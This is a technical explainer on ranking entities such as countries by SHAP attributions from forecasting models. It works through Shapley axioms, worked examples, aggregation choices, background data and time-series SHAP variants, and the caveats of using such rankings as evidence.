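# SHAP influence rankings from forecasting models: assumptions, cost and use as regulatory evidence

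## How SHAP turns a forecast into a ranking of entities

A SHAP influence ranking orders countries, firms, markets or other units by how much their data contribute to a forecasting model's output. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a single model output among the inputs that produced it, based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture. To get a ranking, an analyst applies SHAP to many forecasts, totals the shares that belong to each unit and sorts the totals. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) describes SHAP as the most popular framework for explaining models in the energy sector, and finance researchers apply it to models of stock returns.

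### Forecasters with inputs from many entities

A forecaster is a fitted model that predicts a future value from past data. The simplest kind might predict a country's inflation from that country's own history. A panel forecaster uses a panel, which is data on several entities (such as countries, firms or markets) over time, and can predict an outcome for one entity from the past of all of them. For example, *Foreign Signal Radar* (Jiao, 2025) predicted the daily returns of individual US shares from the previous four weekly returns of 47 foreign stock markets, a total of 188 inputs.

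The coefficients of a linear regression give some idea of which inputs matter to its forecasts. A neural network, or a random forest that averages hundreds of decision trees, has no comparably short list of coefficients. SHAP provides a post-hoc explanation, which means that a separate method explains the model's output after training. In its general form, SHAP does not need access to the model's internals. The analyst changes the inputs, records the resulting outputs and uses the differences to calculate how much each input contributed to the forecast.

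### The Shapley value

SHAP's method of assigning credit comes from cooperative game theory, which studies players who can earn something together. A value function v assigns each set of players S, called a coalition, the amount v(S) that it would earn by itself. The empty coalition earns zero. The problem is how to divide what all the players earn together.

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a total among the players who produce it together. Players join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the total, averaged over all possible orders. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) gives the example of a landlord who owns a cornfield but does no work, and peasants who work but own no land. A coalition without the landlord harvests nothing, so the landlord's share equals the value of the crop averaged over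 every number of peasants who might have joined first.

For a forecaster, the players are the inputs, or groups of inputs. A coalition is a set of players whose actual values the analyst feeds to the model while hiding the rest. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the analyst has to put something in the gaps, and v(S) is usually the model's average output over the fill-in values. With n players in the full set N, the credit φᵢ of player i is

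φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of coalition S come before i in a random order. The second is the amount i adds to S. With three players, i comes first with probability 1/3 and last with probability 1/3, and each of the other two players is the only one before i with probability 1/6.

A forecast with two countries is small enough to do by hand. Let the forecaster be

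f = 0.5a + 0.2b + 0.1ab

where a and b are the latest readings from countries A and B. The last term is an interaction: a high reading in one country raises the effect of the other. Suppose a = 1 and b = 3, and let zero stand in for a hidden reading. Filling gaps from one fixed reference input is the set-up that Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call Baseline Shapley. The coalition values are v(A) = 0.5, v(B) = 0.6 and v(AB) = 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.4. With both readings hidden the output is zero.

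| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B, then A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.75 |

So A receives 0.65 and B receives 0.75. Neither country alone produces any of the interaction term's 0.3 contribution to the forecast, and SHAP assigns half of it to each.

### What the four properties require

The usual argument for dividing credit this way is that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four particular properties.

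Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the forecast minus the model's output with everything hidden. Here that output is zero, so the shares add up to the forecast, 0.65 + 0.75 = 1.4.

Symmetry requires equal credit for two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. The null-player property requires zero credit for a player who adds nothing to any coalition. Additivity requires that, if a forecaster is the sum of two smaller ones, each player's credit in the large forecaster equals the sum of its credits in the two small ones. This is convenient for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. According to Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Shapley's own formulation had only three axioms, because its efficiency axiom included the null-player condition.

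*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for dividing model outputs, outlines the proof that no other rule satisfies all four properties. Any value function can be written as a sum of simple games, in each of which one group of players earns a fixed amount if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. The two-country forecast is the sum of three such games, worth 0.5 to A alone, 0.6 to B alone, and 0.3 to A and B jointly. In each game, the null-player property gives outsiders nothing, while symmetry and efficiency together force an equal split among the members. Additivity then requires each player's shares to be summed, so A must receive 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 and B must receive 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75.

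But the four properties determine how credit is divided only after someone has chosen the value function v, and they don't determine which one to choose. Suppose the forecaster and the readings stay the same, but 2 rather than 0 replaces a hidden reading from B. The output with both countries hidden is now 0.4, which leaves 1.0 to divide, and the formula gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. B drops from first place to second, even though all four properties hold in both calculations.

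Sundararajan and Najmi reviewed the published ways of applying the Shapley value to models and found that they differ in how they use the model, the training data and the case under study. They describe the large differences in the results as "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". That is a little harsh, because the theorem still holds for each value function separately, but it is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the theorem to show that a particular set of SHAP values is the only correct one. Sarpong and Commey say more mildly that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in these methods.

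### How the Shapley value became SHAP

Researchers used Shapley's formula to divide a model's output among its inputs well before the term SHAP existed. One early method, Shapley regression values, retrained a linear model on every subset of the inputs and compared the predictions. A later method, from Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, avoided retraining by filling in hidden inputs with samples from the training data, which requires much less computation.

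Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought these together with several methods that had no connection to game theory. They observed that six existing techniques all explain a model's output as a constant plus one contribution for each input that is present. They proved that only one explanation of this form has the following three properties, and that its contributions are Shapley values. Local accuracy requires the constant and the contributions to sum to the model's output. Missingness requires an absent input to receive zero credit. Consistency requires that an input's credit not fall when the model changes so that the input's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of the other inputs.

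Lundberg and Lee's theorem holds only "for a given simplified input mapping", that is, for a given way of treating hidden inputs. They proposed using the model's expected output given the values of the visible inputs, but for computation they often replaced this with a simpler average that treats the inputs as independent. Both versions are still used, the first as conditional SHAP and the second as marginal SHAP, and they can disagree when entities are correlated. In either version, a SHAP value is a player's average effect on the value function over all orders in which the analyst can reveal the players.

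Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear forecaster with independent inputs, the SHAP value of an input is its coefficient times the difference between its current value and its average. If the reference is a fixed number, that number replaces the average.

### From single forecasts to a ranking

SHAP by itself stops at a single forecast. Everything between there and a ranking is the analyst's own arithmetic, and a simplified model makes that arithmetic easy to check. Take three countries and drop the interaction:

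f = 0.5a + 0.2b + 0c

Country C supplies data to the forecaster, but the coefficient for C is zero. With zero as the reference, the SHAP values are 0.5a for A, 0.2b for B and 0 for C. Here are four weeks of invented readings.

| Week | a | b | c | Forecast | SHAP, A | SHAP, B | SHAP, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −4 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
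| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 | 5 | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average | | | | | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average of absolute values | | | | | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0 |

The analyst first computes SHAP values for each forecast. This requires choosing the players, the background data that replace the values of absent players (here a single row of zeros), and whether to explain forecasts from the model's training period or a later one. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that Shapley's axioms, applied to a model with several outputs, require a separate division of credit for each output. A model that forecasts several weeks at once therefore has a separate set of SHAP values for each forecast horizon, and the analyst must also choose how to merge them, because the axioms don't specify a method.

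The next step is to take absolute values before averaging. Without this step, A's contributions cancel over the four weeks, so its average is zero and it ties with a country that the forecaster ignores. With it, A ranks first. This is why nearly everyone uses mean absolute SHAP, the average size of a player's SHAP values over many forecasts. This measure discards direction, so a country that always pushes the forecast up can get the same score as one that pushes it up and down by equal amounts.

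Users of rankings seldom mention that taking absolute values also breaks efficiency and additivity. In week 2 the absolute values sum to 0.9, while the forecast is −0.1. Additivity fails because the absolute value of a sum is generally not the sum of the absolute values. A null player still scores zero, and two players who are symmetric in every forecast still tie. But mean absolute SHAP is not a Shapley value of the forecasts, and the uniqueness theorem does not cover it.

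Averaging over time gives every week the same weight, so the ranking depends on the period chosen. B ranks above A in week 1, but A ranks above B in each of the other three weeks. Averaging obscures rare events most. An entity that moves the forecast by 5 in one week out of a hundred, and by nothing otherwise, scores 0.05 and ranks below an entity that moves it by 0.1 every week. Someone worried about crises might prefer to use the maximum, or an average over bad weeks only.

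SHAP values are in the units of the predicted variable, which matters when an analyst pools forecasts of different things. *Quantifying USA tariffs effect* (2025), a study of stock-market indices, warns that the absolute sizes of SHAP values are therefore not comparable across markets and mainly reflect each index's price level. Analysts commonly address this by rescaling the target. Hertel and colleagues, whose model forecasts electricity demand in part of Germany, report SHAP values in standard deviations of demand, where one standard deviation is about 1,550 megawatts.

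The analyst then sums by entity. In the three-country model each country has only one input, so this step changes nothing. In a real panel each entity has several inputs, typically one for each lag (the value one week back, two weeks back and so on), and its score depends on whether the analyst takes absolute values before or after adding. Suppose that in every forecast one lag of a market contributes +0.5 and another contributes −0.4. Taking absolute values first gives the market a score of 0.9, which measures how much its separate inputs move the forecast. Adding first gives 0.1, the size of the market's net effect. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026), a method for time-series forecasters, gives each combination of lag and variable its own share and takes absolute values before adding.

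Summing absolute values also tends to favour entities with many inputs. A country with ten data series has ten values added to its total, some of which reflect noise, while a country with one series has only one. Dividing by the number of inputs removes this advantage but penalises a country with one strong series and nine that contribute little. The sum and the average give the same ranking when every entity has the same number of inputs.

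Last, the analyst sorts the entities by score. In the three-country model, the order is A, B, C, with scores of 0.75, 0.4 and 0. Published lists often keep the order but omit the scores, so readers cannot tell whether the leader is far ahead or barely ahead. Sorting produces a first place even when the scores differ only by chance. Someone also decides where the list ends and whether entities with nearly equal scores should share a place.

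### Three things "influence" may mean

People who read such a list usually want to know which entities have influence, but "influence" has at least three relevant meanings.

One claim is that the model relies on the entity, meaning that its output changes when the entity's data change. In the three-country model, the equation shows that the output responds to A and B, more strongly per unit to A, and does not respond to C. We can establish whether and how much a model relies on an entity from the fitted model itself, without knowing what later happened in the world.

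A model can rely on an entity's data without forecasting better because of them, so checking whether the data improve the forecasts requires the actual outcomes. Suppose the true figure for week 1 was 0.5. The model would have forecast exactly 0.5 with B's reading hidden, but the reading raised the forecast to 1.1, so relying on B made that week's forecast worse. Zhao and colleagues measure this effect by using the negative of the squared forecast error as their value function. An input's share is therefore positive if keeping it reduced the error and negative if keeping it increased the error.

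Influence can also be measured in other ways. *Quantifying USA tariffs effect* reports both SHAP values and how much out-of-sample fit falls when the values of one input are shuffled. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which the analyst retrains the model for every coalition and uses its goodness of fit as the payoff. This version measures how much the data help in building a new forecasting model, which can differ from how much they help an existing one. If two countries publish nearly identical series, a new model trained without one of them may still forecast well, while an existing model that uses both may make large errors when one disappears.

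The remaining meaning is that the entity causes the outcome. In this sense, country A influences the outcome if an interest rate rise by its central bank would change what actually happens. This is a claim about how economies would respond to an outside intervention. Sarpong and Commey treat causal analysis as a separate task from attribution, one that needs assumptions about the process that generated the data. The three-country equation contains no such assumptions. Country C could drive both A and B and still have a coefficient of zero if the model picked up C's effect through the data from A and B.

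## Choosing what receives credit: entities, lags and horizons

Before computing SHAP values, the analyst must choose the players, the units that receive credit. A forecasting model that uses eight exchange rates over the last 24 days has 192 inputs, one for each rate on each day. Each input is a cell, meaning a single series at a single lag. The analyst can make every cell a player or merge cells into larger players: a window of consecutive days, the whole history of one series, or all the series of one entity. If entities are the players, a country's inflation, output and interest-rate series together receive one share of credit.

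Treating each cell as a player can show that a model reacts to last week's reading and not last month's, which treating each entity as a player can't. Entity players are far fewer, so they need less computation, and they give one value per entity, as a ranking of entities requires. Many analysts compute cell values and add them up by entity, but these sums generally differ from the values computed with entities as players.

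### Why cell values do not add up to an entity's value

Suppose country A supplies two readings, a₁ from last week and a₂ from the week before, while country B supplies only one, b. The forecaster is

f = 0.15b + 0.6a₁a₂b

All three readings equal 1, so the forecast is 0.75. Zero replaces any hidden reading. The interaction term adds its 0.6 only when all three readings are visible, so the last reading revealed receives all the credit for it. With cells as players, each reading comes last in a third of the orderings and receives 0.2 from this term. With entities as players, A's two readings are revealed together, so A and B each come last in half the orderings and receive 0.3.

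| Players | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cells | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.40 | 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Two entities | 0.30 | 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.45 | 0.75 |

The two calculations use the same model, readings and reference, but A ranks first in one and B in the other because the coalitions differ. The cell game includes coalitions that split A, such as a₁ and b without a₂, and the entity game does not. The cell game divides an interaction equally among its cells, while the entity game divides it equally among the entities, so an entity that supplies more of the cells gets a larger share in the cell game. Both games split a product of one cell from A and one from B in half.

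Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, proved that the two routes agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group of inputs, and the groups are statistically independent. They note that real applications rarely meet both conditions. In their simulations with linear models, the gap between the routes widened as the inputs became more correlated, while pairwise interactions between groups made no visible difference. Correlation had this effect because they used conditional SHAP, in which revealing one reading also changes the fill-in values for the readings correlated with it. Under marginal SHAP, a linear model gives the same entity totals by both routes, however correlated the inputs are.

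They also report a large gap for a non-linear model whose inputs interact in pairs across groups, even when all the inputs are independent. This is puzzling, because pairwise terms are split in half in both games. They estimated each expected value from 1,000 random draws, so sampling error may account for some of the gap.

The same problem appears when software splits one variable into several columns. A country's exchange-rate regime, for example, might enter a model as three columns of zeros and ones. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, show that adding up the columns' SHAP values generally gives the wrong value for the original variable. Treating each column as a separate player also changes the values of every other variable. In their simulated example, changing the coding reversed the sign of some values.

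Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025), in *ShaTS*, compared grouping before and after the Shapley calculation on data from a small water treatment plant under staged cyberattacks. For the 21 attacks that a neural network had detected, they checked whether the top-ranked device was the one under attack. It was in 14 cases when each device was a player, and in 6 when they computed cell values first and then added them up by device. The top-ranked stage of the plant was the one under attack in 19 and 8 cases, respectively.

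The choice of players may not explain all of these big differences. The cell calculation estimated values for 690 cells from 3,428 coalitions, while the device calculation had only 44 players and used 880 coalitions for each, so the cell values probably contained more sampling error. The attacked device is also not necessarily the one the network relied on.

An analyst who wants both cell-level detail and correct entity totals can use the Owen value, which averages only over orders in which all the cells of an entity are added consecutively. In the example above, a₁ and a₂ receive 0.15 each, and their sum matches A's 0.30 in the entity game. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) calls this match the quotient game property and notes that ordinary Shapley values lack it. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure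 using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) calls sums of ordinary single-input values "trivial" group explainers because their calculation ignores the groups.

Treating an entity's entire history as one player means hiding it all at once, which can produce an off-manifold input, a combination of values that real data hardly ever contain. Jullum and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they see no reason to prefer using smaller players and adding up their credit afterwards. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on two noisy copies of the same signal plus six irrelevant series, and measured how much accuracy the model lost when they hid both copies. The pair received credit for about 104% of that loss when each cell was a player, but about 347%, divided unevenly between the copies, when each whole series was a player.

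### Adding up over lags, series and horizons

Analysts who start from cell values must combine them, and the rule they use can determine the ranking. Suppose two entities have the following SHAP values in one forecast.

| Entity | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 | Sum of absolute values | Absolute value of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

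The sum of absolute values helps an analyst find where a single faulty reading could do the most damage. The absolute value of the sum gives the size of the net effect, which is usually what people mean when they ask about an entity. If the forecaster has no interactions and the analyst uses marginal SHAP, the absolute value of the sum also equals the absolute value of A's SHAP value when A is treated as a single player.

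Neighbouring lags often receive credit of opposite signs because many forecasting models respond to changes. Suppose a model includes the terms 0.3a₁ − 0.3a₂, both readings are 1 and the reference is zero. The two cells receive +0.3 and −0.3, so entity A scores 0.6 on the sum of absolute values, even though its readings haven't changed and together contribute nothing to the forecast. If the programmer had supplied the change a₁ − a₂ as a single input, A would score zero. The sum of absolute values is therefore a poor default for ranking entities, because it depends partly on how the programmer coded the data.

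Taking absolute values before adding favours entities with many series, which can decide a ranking. Suppose country C supplies ten series, each of which moves every forecast by 0.05, up or down at random, and country D supplies one series that moves every forecast by 0.4. Taking absolute values first gives C a score of 0.5 and D a score of 0.4. Adding first cancels most of C's movements and reduces its score to about 0.12, so D ranks first. If C's ten series all moved each forecast in the same direction, C would score 0.5 under both rules and should rank first.

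The same issue arises when averaging over forecast horizons. An entity might raise the forecast for next week by 0.2 and lower the forecast for three weeks later by 0.2. Its signed average is zero, but its average absolute value is 0.2. Someone who plans around the average forecast for the month should use the signed average, which by additivity is the SHAP value of that average forecast, while someone who acts on each week's forecast separately should use absolute values. Any average also gives more weight to horizons with larger SHAP values. Ranking entities separately for each horizon avoids these problems but makes the table longer.

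A single reading is also an input to several forecasts, as lag 1 this week, lag 2 next week and so on. In *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022) add up the reading's SHAP values over all the forecasts that include it. The total shows how much one date, such as the day of a market crash, affected the model's output over the following weeks.

### What the time-series variants treat as a player

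Researchers have published many versions of SHAP for time series, and the choice of players accounts for much of the difference between them.

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The players can be whole series, whole time steps or groups of cells. To limit their number, TimeSHAP merges older time steps into one player. It splits the history into an older and a more recent part, computes the Shapley value of each from four coalitions, and moves the boundary back until the older part's value falls below a threshold. For a model that detects bank account takeovers, this shortened flagged sequences to about 10% of their original length. But the threshold applies to the older part's net value, so large contributions of opposite sign within it could cancel and go unnoticed.

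*WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2022) treats each window of consecutive time steps as one player. It reports that merging every 10 adjacent points in series of 120 hourly steps cut computing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) suggests using the method on forecasts of sovereign default, to tell whether the model is reacting to a year of gradual deterioration or to a shock in the last week. If a window covers every country's data, its value shows which period the model is reacting to but not which country. Some analysts convert window values back into values for single time points. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025), which compares eight ways of dividing a series, does this with a correction for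 segment length. Any such conversion is a convention, because the calculation doesn't measure the influence of individual points within a window.

Fixed windows may split the patterns that a model uses. Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, instead derive the players from the data. Their method first groups series that are statistically dependent on each other, then divides each group's history at the dates where it detects a shift in the data's distribution. Each player is one group of series over one of these periods. They report that, on all four of their datasets, the method was better than five other SHAP methods at identifying the inputs whose removal changes the output most. However, the design is awkward for ranking countries because a group may contain series from several countries and the periods can differ from one forecast to the next, so the analyst has no fixed set of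 players to average over.

*TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) trains a second model, made of decision trees, to reproduce the forecaster's past forecasts, and then explains that second model. Its inputs are understandable quantities, such as last week's sales, the highest value in the last three days, or whether the date is a holiday. These inputs are the players, and a fast algorithm for trees computes their SHAP values. The method handles only one target series but allows outside variables. Its main weakness is that the second model can give forecasts similar to the forecaster's for different reasons. The same reading can also receive credit more than once, for instance as yesterday's value and as part of a three-day maximum.

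Linear time-series models need none of these methods. Villani and colleagues derive SHAP formulas for a family of these models up to VARMAX, which predicts several series together from their past values, past random shocks and outside variables. As in Lundberg and Lee's result for linear forecasters, a cell's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the actual reading and the fill-in value.

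The published VARMAX formula shows the coefficient that links a series to its own forecast, but a ranking of foreign influences on country A needs the coefficients that link other countries' series to A's forecast. The derivation for past shocks replaces each shock with the change in the series from one period to the next, but a shock in these models is the part of a reading that the model did not predict, which generally differs from that change. The formula is sound for past values and outside variables, and an analyst can often rewrite a model with shocks so that it contains only those.

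### Explaining the forecast or its error

So far we have divided a forecast among the players. We can also divide its accuracy among them if the value function measures forecast error. In the first week of the earlier three-country example, the forecast was 1.1 and the true figure was 0.5. Let a coalition's value be minus the squared error of its forecast.

| Visible readings | Forecast | Minus squared error |
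|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.25 |
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.01 |
| A and B | 1.1 | −0.36 |

The prediction-based SHAP values are +0.5 for A and +0.6 for B. The loss-based values are −0.05 and −0.06. Either reading alone would have improved the forecast, but together they made it overshoot. The method divides the resulting increase in loss almost equally between them.

Loss-based values need the true outcome, so nobody can compute them on the day of the forecast. They suit reviews of a forecaster's record. The players can also be something other than inputs, such as component models. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) uses three component models as players to explain why a bank's estimate of loan losses missed the actual figure. These models predict defaults, the loss on each default, and early repayments. The calculation starts from the actual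 values and adds a component to a coalition by replacing the actual value with that component's estimate.

For rankings, loss-based values have an advantage over mean absolute SHAP because they can be averaged without taking absolute values. Because of additivity, the average of a player's signed values over many forecasts is its exact Shapley share of the average reduction in error, and the players' scores add up to that reduction. A player with a negative score made the forecasts worse on average.

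### TempShap

Zhao and colleagues' TempShap, from October 2026, treats each cell as a player and uses the squared-error payoff just described, calculated separately for every forecast, target and horizon. It replaces hidden cells with their series' average in the training data. For a model that forecasts each of the next 24 days from 24 days of data on eight series, TempShap produces 24 values for each of the 192 cells every time the model makes a forecast.

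TempShap summarises these values in two profiles for each series. The lag profile averages the absolute values over forecasts and horizons, and shows which part of the past matters. The horizon profile averages them over forecasts and lags, and shows how the series' contribution changes at longer horizons. TempShap ranks each series by the sum of its horizon profile.

To test the lag profile, Zhao and colleagues made artificial data in which one series mattered only around lag 9.5 and another only around lag 17.5, counting from the oldest. TempShap estimated the centres at 9.7 and 17.0. In a similar test with centres at 9 and 17, whole-series and fixed-window players couldn't separate the two lags, and GroupSegment-SHAP placed them at 13.0 and 11.5. GroupSegment-SHAP had done well in Kim and Park's own experiments, so the comparison depends heavily on the test used.

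The real data included eight daily exchange rates, with the Australian rate as the target. Zhao and colleagues trained three forecasters: an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), a Transformer, and a linear model called DLinear. The Australian rate's own history ranked first in all three. The average lag was 14.3 for the LSTM and 11.5 for the other two, the value a completely flat profile would give. The ranking of the eight rates settled at the first day of the horizon for the LSTM and the fourth for the others. When they switched from explaining the error to explaining the forecast, first place stayed the same in eight of nine combinations of dataset and model, changing only for DLinear on the exchange rates.

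They then checked whether highly ranked cells mattered to accuracy. They ranked the cells using 24 forecasts, then tested the ranking on another 24 by replacing cells with their training averages in rank order, a tenth of the input at a time. A ranking scores well if accuracy drops early. The rival rankings included leave-one-out, which hides one cell at a time, and PAX-TS, which measures how the forecast reacts to small local changes. Three datasets, three models and three training runs gave 27 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues later repeated the test with a more realistic replacement, which estimates each deleted cell from the cells that remain.

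| Ranking of cells | Replacement | Wins against leave-one-out | Wins against PAX-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempShap, signed | Training average | 26 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| TempShap, absolute values | Training average | 16 of 27 | 14 of 27 |
| TempShap, signed | Estimate from remaining cells | 11 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| TempShap, absolute values | Estimate from remaining cells | 21 of 27 | 17 of 27 |

The signed ranking leads only with the crude replacement and falls behind with the realistic one. Estimates of the deleted cells were sometimes poor on the electricity transformer dataset, but excluding it still leaves the signed ranking ahead of leave-one-out in only 5 of 18 comparisons. Even with the crude replacement, its lead on the exchange rates was clear only for DLinear, where it scored 1.82 against 0.98 for PAX-TS. For the LSTM it was slightly behind, at 0.94 against 0.97.

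These tests also concern single cells. TempShap ranks whole series using absolute values, and Zhao and colleagues didn't run a deletion test on that ranking. I would be cautious about citing the 26 wins to support a list of countries or currencies.

### Relevance measures for lags

*Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado, July 2026) proposes two measures for forecasters that use only the past of the series they predict. The autorelevance function replaces one lag at a time with an estimate from the other lags and records either the squared change in the forecast or the increase in squared error. The partial autorelevance function uses Shapley values to divide the reduction in average squared error over the test period among the lags. Cardenas and colleagues rescale the values to sum to 1.

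They prefer to fill in a hidden lag with the forecaster's one-step-ahead prediction for that date. This keeps the inputs plausible, but they acknowledge that a bad forecaster will produce bad fill-in values.

In one simulation, each value depended directly only on the previous value (coefficient 0.4) and the value three steps back (coefficient −0.5). Both measures gave lags 1 and 3 the most credit, whether the forecaster was a classical linear model or a neural network. On monthly airline passenger numbers from 1949 to 1960, the classical model's main lags were 1, 12 and 13, as statisticians would expect from a yearly cycle. The neural network's main lags also included lag 9. Cardenas and colleagues leave extending the measures to several series for future work, so for now they can show which lags of an entity's own history matter but cannot rank entities.

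### What to state alongside a ranking

Analysts need to decide separately how to treat an entity's own lags, because these often dominate, as the Australian rate did. Suppose the first section's forecaster, f = 0.5a + 0.2b + 0.1ab, predicts country A's next reading, with a = 1 and b = 3. If both countries are players, B receives 0.75, even if the analyst leaves A off the published list. If the analyst keeps A's reading visible in every coalition, B receives credit for the whole interaction and scores 0.9. The second score measures what B's data add when A's past is already known, which is often more useful.

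Whether to count own lags matters even more when a ranking pools forecasts for many countries. If own lags count, a country can reach the top because its past predicts its own future well, even if it has no effect on the forecasts for other countries. Jiao's model for forecasting US share returns avoids the issue because all its inputs are foreign market returns.

Readers need to know at least the following five choices to interpret a ranking or reproduce it.

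| Choice | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The predicted variable and its units, and whether the values explain the forecast or its error | Country A's monthly inflation in percentage points; the forecast |
| Horizon | How many steps ahead, and how the analyst combined several horizons | One and six months ahead, ranked separately |
| Players | Which series and lags make up one player | All series and all 12 lags of each country |
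| Aggregation rule | The order of adding, taking absolute values and averaging | Absolute value of each country's share in each forecast, then the mean over 120 forecasts |
| Own lags | Ranked, left off the list, or visible in every coalition | Visible in every coalition |

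## Choosing the background data

After choosing the players, the analyst must choose the background data, which supplies replacement values for hidden players. It is usually a sample of rows from the training set. For marginal SHAP, software fills the hidden inputs from each background row in turn, runs the forecaster each time and averages the outputs. Hiding every input gives the mean forecast over the background. SHAP values divide the difference between the actual forecast and that mean among the players, so every SHAP value is a comparison with the background.

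*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) shows how SHAP values depend on the background data, using a model that only adds up its four inputs, which are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against a background of zeros, the SHAP values are also 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against 100 random rows with values between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93, because all four inputs are below the background average of about 5. Both sets are correct, but few people would guess from the negative values that the model is a simple sum.

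### The linear case

The first section's formula for linear forecasters takes only a few steps to derive. Let βᵢ be the coefficient of input i, xᵢ its current value, μᵢ its background mean and c a constant. In coalition S, each visible input contributes βᵢxᵢ, and each hidden input contributes βᵢμᵢ on average:

v(S) = c + Σ over i in S of βᵢxᵢ + Σ over i not in S of βᵢμᵢ

Revealing input i replaces βᵢμᵢ with βᵢxᵢ and changes nothing else. The difference is the same for every coalition, so averaging over all orders leaves it unchanged:

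φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

Lundberg and Lee gave this formula for independent inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that under marginal SHAP it also holds when the inputs are correlated.

Changing the background means can reverse a ranking, just as changing the fill-in value did in the first section. For example, if f = 0.5a + 0.2b and both readings equal 3, whether a or b ranks higher depends on their background means.

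| Background means (A, B) | Mean forecast over the background | SHAP, A | SHAP, B | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1.0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 2.1 |
| (0, 2) | 0.4 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 2.1 |

Suppose inputs A and B both have a reading of 3. If A's mean in the background data is 2 and B's is much lower, B ranks first, because 3 is only a little high for A but very high for B. If the two means are swapped, A ranks first by a wide margin.

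SHAP values for a linear forecaster depend only on the background means, but when the forecaster includes interactions, they also depend on the individual rows. Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that a marginal SHAP value is the average of the values obtained by using each background row as the only reference. Suppose the forecaster is f = 0.5a + 0.2b + 0.1ab and the readings are still 3, so the forecast is 3.0. Against the single row (2, 0), A receives 0.65 and B receives 1.35. Against (0, 2), A receives 2.25 and B receives 0.35. A background of both rows therefore gives A 1.45 and B 0.85. Replacing the two rows with their average, (1, 1), gives 1.40 and 0.80. These values are close, but they explain the difference from the forecast at the average row (0.8) rather than from the average of the two rows' forecasts (0.7).

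Averaging over background rows can also hide an input that matters. Merrick and Taly explained one hourly forecast of 210 bicycle rentals. The hour of the day accounted for only 3 of those rentals on average, yet it had the largest attribution of any input in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual background rows. Its large positive and negative attributions had cancelled in the average. Mean absolute SHAP doesn't prevent this, because the analyst takes absolute values only after the software has averaged over the background.

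### Volatility and scale

The linear formula also shows why volatile entities tend to rank high. Suppose an input's readings are normally distributed around the background mean, with standard deviation σ. Their average distance from the mean is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, so mean absolute SHAP is about 0.80 × |β| × σ.

In the example, if A's standard deviation is 1, A scores 0.40. If B's standard deviation is 3, B scores 0.48 and ranks first. If it is 2, B scores 0.32 and ranks second. B overtakes A when its standard deviation is more than 2.5 times A's, even though one unit of A always moves the forecast 2.5 times as much as one unit of B. These standard deviations come from the readings in the forecasts under study, so the same forecaster can produce different rankings for a quiet year and a turbulent one.

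Whether a ranking should count volatility depends on the question. It should if the question is whose data moved the forecasts most over a period. An analyst who wants to know which country's reading would matter most if each rose by one point should instead use the coefficients, or the change in the forecast if the model isn't linear. Units are less of a concern because, in an ordinary regression, recording B in basis points instead of percentage points multiplies its readings by 100 and divides its fitted coefficient by 100, leaving the SHAP values unchanged.

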